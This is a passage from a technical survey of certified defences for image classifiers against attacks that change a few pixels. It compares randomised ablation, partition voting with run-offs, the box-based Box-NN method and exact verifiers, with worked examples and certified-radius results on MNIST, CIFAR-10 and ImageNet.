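If the winning class has a share above ½ + Δ, it still has a majority after the attack. For MNIST with k = 45, eight changes give Δ = 0.378, so the winner needs more than 87.8% of the vote. At twelve changes Δ exceeds ½, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most eleven changes.

Keeping fewer pixels makes Δ grow more slowly but gives the base classifier less information. With 5 pixels, the vote classifies only 32% of MNIST digits correctly. With 45, accuracy is 96.7% and the median certified radius is 8 pixels. With 100, accuracy rises to 98.8% but the median falls to 4. The median is over the whole test set, and a misclassified image counts as having a radius below zero. The method reached a median of 7 pixels on CIFAR-10 with 78.3% accuracy, and 16 on ImageNet with 61.0%.

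The base classifier can distinguish blank pixels from real ones. For greyscale images, Levine and Feizi encoded a value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a blank as (0, 0), which matches no shade of grey. Another method from the same year replaced the dropped pixels with random values, so its classifier could not distinguish real pixels from random ones. That method had a median radius of 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

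These certificates may greatly understate the classifier's robustness. When Levine and Feizi attacked the MNIST version on 275 digits, the median successful attack changed 31 pixels, almost four times the certified median, though a stronger attack might need to change fewer.

### A better count of the runner-up's votes

Jia and colleagues proved that their version of the certificate gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can support. They used the fact that a vote share must be a whole number of pixel choices divided by the total number of choices. This refinement made a negligible difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

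Estimating the runner-up's share directly brought the practical gain. In their experiments, Levine and Feizi in effect assumed that every vote not cast for the winner went to a single rival. Suppose that on MNIST with k = 45 the winner has 75% of the vote, the runner-up has 5%, and the rest is spread over the other classes. Under the majority rule, Δ must be below 0.25, which allows four changed pixels. An attack can at worst lower the winner's share by Δ and raise the runner-up's by Δ, so a certificate that uses the actual gap of 70 points only needs Δ below 0.35, which allows seven.

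The better estimate raised certified accuracy at five pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. The method still needs up to 100,000 network runs per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Votes from separate groups of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, remove the randomness. They divide the pixels into T non-overlapping groups and train a small network on each. Each network casts one vote. A changed pixel belongs to only one group, so it can change only one vote, and moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the number of changed pixels is at most half the gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. For example, if 38 of 60 networks vote for "3" and 13 for "8", the gap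 is 25 and twelve changes are safe.

Grouping every T-th pixel together gives each network a coarse view of the whole picture. This grouping raised certified accuracy by up to 11.9 points on MNIST and 15.6 on CIFAR-10 compared with random groups.

A run-off uses the votes for less popular labels. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes, and in the second round each network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. To change the result, an attacker must either push the winning label out of the top two or get another label into the second round that beats it. The certified radius is determined by whichever option requires changing fewer pixels. The run-off raised the median radius from 9 to 12 on MNIST and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10.

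The certificate is deterministic and takes about 3 milliseconds per MNIST image, over 200 times faster than randomised ablation. It also holds if an attacker alters the same pixels in the training images, because the networks for the other groups don't use those pixels. However, the method reduces accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 median of 13, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 115 networks that each use about nine pixels, and the vote is right on 62.4% of unaltered images.

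### Distance to a box

The classifier in the strong-localisation theorem depends on the distance from an input to each class's set. Under l0, that distance, counted in changed values, is hard to compute for a set of arbitrary shape. It is easy for an axis-aligned box, which allows each value x_i its own interval from a_i to b_i. An attacker can set a changed value to anything, so a single change is enough to bring any value into its interval, however far outside it was. Values already inside can stay as they are. The distance is therefore

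dist(x, B) = the number of values x_i that lie outside [a_i, b_i].

A box tilted relative to the pixel axes would lack this property, because changing one pixel value could affect several of its constraints at once.

One box per class is too crude for real images, so Box-NN stores many boxes, each with a label, and gives an input the label of the nearest one. Let d₁ be the distance to that box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Pal and colleagues proved that the label cannot change if the number of changed values is less than

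(d₂ − d₁)/2.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If an attacker changes t values, the distance to any box rises or falls by at most t. The nearest box with the original label is then at most d₁ + t away, and every box with another label is at least d₂ − t away. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as d₁ + t < d₂ − t.

Suppose an image has nine pixels. One box, labelled "dark", allows values from 0 to 0.3 at every pixel, and the other, labelled "bright", allows values from 0.7 to 1. An image with eight dark pixels and one bright one is at distance 1 from the dark box and 8 from the bright box. The margin is 7, so changing three pixels cannot flip the answer. Changing four can, since turning four of the dark pixels bright makes the distances 5 and 4.

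If the margin is even, changing half that many pixels can produce a tie. For example, an image with seven dark pixels, one bright pixel and one mid-grey pixel has distances 2 and 8. The theorem guarantees safety against only two changes, because turning three dark pixels bright makes both distances 5. But the formula Pal and colleagues give for certified accuracy counts this image as safe against three changes. Every image with an even margin may therefore have a reported radius that is one too large.

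### Learning the boxes

Each box starts centred on a randomly selected training image and extends 0.1 above and below every pixel value. On MNIST, such a box fills at most about 10^-548 of the pixel cube. Gradient descent then moves the sides of the boxes to increase the average certified radius.

The exact radius gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because moving a side slightly usually leaves every count unchanged. Pal and colleagues therefore made several approximations for training:

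- **A soft minimum.** The exact minimum depends on a single box, so only that box would learn from a given image. They replaced it with a weighted average of the distances, in which a box at distance c has weight proportional to exp(−τc). With τ = 1 and two boxes at distances 10 and 12, the result is 10.24, and both boxes receive a gradient. They describe this step as crucial.
- **A clipped margin.** Margins above 50 count as 50, which stops a few very distant boxes from dominating the training.
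- **A relaxed count.** A value outside its interval contributes its distance from the interval instead of 1.
- **A penalty for errors.** A misclassified image contributes its margin with a minus sign.

(The training formulas as printed subtract the two distances in the wrong order.)

The relaxed count equals the l1 distance from the image to the box, so training optimises a different norm from the one in the certificate. In the nine-pixel example, a pixel value of 0.31 adds 0.01 to the relaxed distance from the dark box but 1 to the certified distance. This mismatch may be one reason Box-NN is difficult to train.

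### The median radii

The table gives each method's best median certified radius, in pixels, and its accuracy on unaltered images at that setting. The figures for Jia and colleagues' method come from tests by Hammoudeh and Lowd.

| Method | MNIST radius | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 radius | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Fashion-MNIST radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% | 16 |
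| Jia and colleagues | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% | – |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, simple vote | 9 | – | 11 | – | – |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, run-off | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% | – |
| Box-NN | 13 | – | – | – | 22 |

Box-NN's lead on MNIST is one pixel and could be due to ties. A reported median of 13 means that at least half the digits have a margin of 26 or more, but the theorem requires a margin of 27 to guarantee robustness to thirteen changes. The proved median is therefore 12 or 13. The lead on Fashion-MNIST is too large to be due to ties, but on that dataset Pal and colleagues compared Box-NN only with the 2019 method.

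A median also gives little information about small attacks. In Pal and colleagues' certified-accuracy curves, Box-NN is below the voting methods when the attacker can change only a few pixels and above them at most larger radii. A user who expects attacks on two or three pixels would do better with a voting method. Such a method can trade radius for accuracy, for instance by using 25 pixel groups or retaining 100 pixels.

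The voting methods do worse at large radii partly because voting limits the radius they can certify. At k = 45, randomised ablation cannot certify more than eleven changes for any digit, and a unanimous vote of 60 networks certifies about 30. To raise these limits, each vote must use fewer pixels. Box-NN uses every pixel at once, and its certified radius can in principle approach half the number of pixels.

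### Localisation or a classifier that fits the norm

Pal and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that defences that use the properties of the data can outperform complicated votes that ignore them. But the certificate holds for any set of boxes, large or small, and for any data, so it does not depend on those properties.

Box-NN can be robust even on data that are not localised. For example, it can use two boxes, one with all values between 0 and ½ and the other with all values between ½ and 1. The distance to the first is the number of bright values and the distance to the second is the number of dark ones, so Box-NN becomes the bright-or-dark classifier from the discussion of l0. Its certificate covers at least twelve changes for every image in the two MNIST-sized classes described there, which fill about a third of the pixel cube.

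Separation between classes produces a large radius. For a digit to have a radius of 13, a box with the right label must be more than 26 pixels closer to it than any box with a wrong label. That such margins exist on MNIST supports the view that distance between classes matters, but it is weak evidence about volume.

The choice of distance probably accounts for much of the gain. Levine and Feizi list earlier results for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which, like Box-NN, compares a digit with stored examples. It classified 96.9% of digits correctly, but the median successful attack changed only ten pixels, fewer than Box-NN is certified to withstand. If that classifier used Euclidean distance, as is usual, a few extreme pixels could outweigh all the others. When Box-NN counts pixels, each has the same limited influence.

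A simple experiment to separate the two explanations would be to round every pixel of the training and test digits to black or white, then classify each test digit by the training digit that differs from it at the fewest pixels. This is Box-NN with one fixed box per training image, each side covering half the range of a pixel, so the same theorem certifies it. If its median radius were close to 13, the distance would explain most of Box-NN's robustness, whereas a much lower radius would mean that the learned boxes contribute too. Pal and colleagues compare Box-NN only with voting methods, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

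The comparison also covers only proved radii, and actual robustness may be greater. Randomised ablation withstood attacks on 31 pixels at the median, so it may be more robust than Box-NN on MNIST despite its smaller certificate. Box-NN's certificate may be loose too, because it is exact only if every changed pixel can move the image away from all the nearby boxes with the right label and towards one with a wrong label, which is not always possible. An attack on Box-NN would help to settle which method is more robust.

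Randomised ablation, like smoothing under l2, ignores the data only in the sense that its proof makes no assumptions about them. It works on MNIST because a digit is recognisable from 45 of its 784 pixels, and that redundancy is a property of the data.

### Why photographs are harder

Pal and colleagues tested Box-NN only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and say its main limitation is that axis-aligned regions are difficult to learn. They attribute this to optimisation and argue that more complicated data still have the geometry the method needs. The theory implies that suitable sets exist if the classes are strongly localised under l0, but not that a manageable number of boxes can describe them.

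Photographs occupy a small volume mainly because neighbouring pixels are similar, and aligned boxes cannot capture this similarity. Suppose two neighbouring pixel values can each be anything from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.05. The possible pairs fill only about 10% of the unit square, yet the smallest aligned box that contains them is the whole square. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured tiny volumes for photographs by using rotated boxes, which can follow such a diagonal strip. Rotated boxes fit the data better, but the l0 distance to them is no longer simple.

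Many small aligned boxes could cover the strip, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of ways in which the images vary. If a class varies in 20 independent ways and each box covers a fifth of the range of each, about 10^14 boxes are needed. The nearest-box rule does not need complete coverage, because it also labels images outside every box. But if a mid-toned photograph's own box extends 0.1 either way, brightening the photograph by 0.15 moves every value outside that box, which makes its distance from the box as large as possible. MNIST avoids much of this problem because its digits are centred on a black background and most of their pixels are close to black or white.

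Pal and colleagues suggest giving up some speed in the distance calculation for more flexible regions. Another option could be to apply Box-NN to features from a neural network, as researchers did with ellipsoids under l2. This is harder for sparse attacks because changing one pixel can alter every feature. The network would have to limit how many features each pixel affects, which Hammoudeh and Lowd already do by giving each pixel to only one network.

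### Exact checks of ordinary networks

Recent work on l0 certificates has mostly verified ordinary networks that use neither a vote nor boxes. The verifier takes a trained network and one image, and tries to prove that no change to ε pixels alters the label. For an MNIST digit and ε = 5, there are about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of pixels, so the verifier has to rule out many sets at once.

Verifiers bound the network's output with linear functions. The worst effect that changing t pixels can have on a linear function is the sum of the t largest effects that single pixels can have. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, proved that this calculation gives the exact bound over the convex hull of the l0 ball, the smallest convex set containing it. They also described the hull as the overlap of a box and a polytope resembling an l1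 ball.

In high dimensions the polytope has almost the same volume as the hull, but it gives much looser bounds. If the three largest pixel effects are 5, 3 and 1 and t = 3, the hull's bound is their sum, 9, while the polytope's is three times the largest, 15. Volume is a poor guide to robustness here too, because a set's sharp corners can contain almost none of its volume and still determine the worst case. Using the hull made the leading exact verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

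*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) improved how a verifier divides the problem when the first bound is inconclusive. Each subproblem requires at least l of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen set. The verifier can make the set smaller, or specify one more pixel that the attacker must change. A proof for a subproblem with few specified pixels covers all the cases that would have branched from it. If the bound still fails once all ε pixels are specified, an exact solver decides the case.

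At five pixels, the method verified 641 of 740 candidate images (86.6%) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. This percentage is not a certified accuracy, because the candidates exclude misclassified images and images for which a search had already found an attack. On the nine MNIST networks that Deng and colleagues tested with up to six changed pixels, the method verified 47% to 72% of all 100 images at five pixels. At six pixels, it verified more than half of the images on only one network. Both Fashion-MNIST networks had a median certified radius of 4, compared with 22 for Box-NN.

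Part of this difference comes from a real weakness of the networks. On one of them, 54 of the 100 digits had a known attack on six pixels or fewer, so no verifier could raise its median above 5. Five of the nine MNIST networks, including this one, had adversarial training against l0 attacks. The verifier has the advantage of working on a network someone already wants to use, whereas the other methods replace the classifier. But each successful proof at five pixels took 75 to 151 seconds on average, and most of the networks had fewer than 5,000 neurons. For CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested one network on ten images at three pixels and verified four of them.

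Among the methods described here, Box-NN therefore has the largest median radius on Fashion-MNIST, and also on MNIST unless ties account for its lead there. Run-off voting has the largest on CIFAR-10, at 13 pixels, and randomised ablation has a median of 16 on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing certificates to attackers who change numerical values by a limited l2 distance and also change a few categorical entries in a table. Its method certified more than 30% of inputs up to an l2 radius of 1.9 when no categorical entries changed, but none beyond 0.75 when two did.
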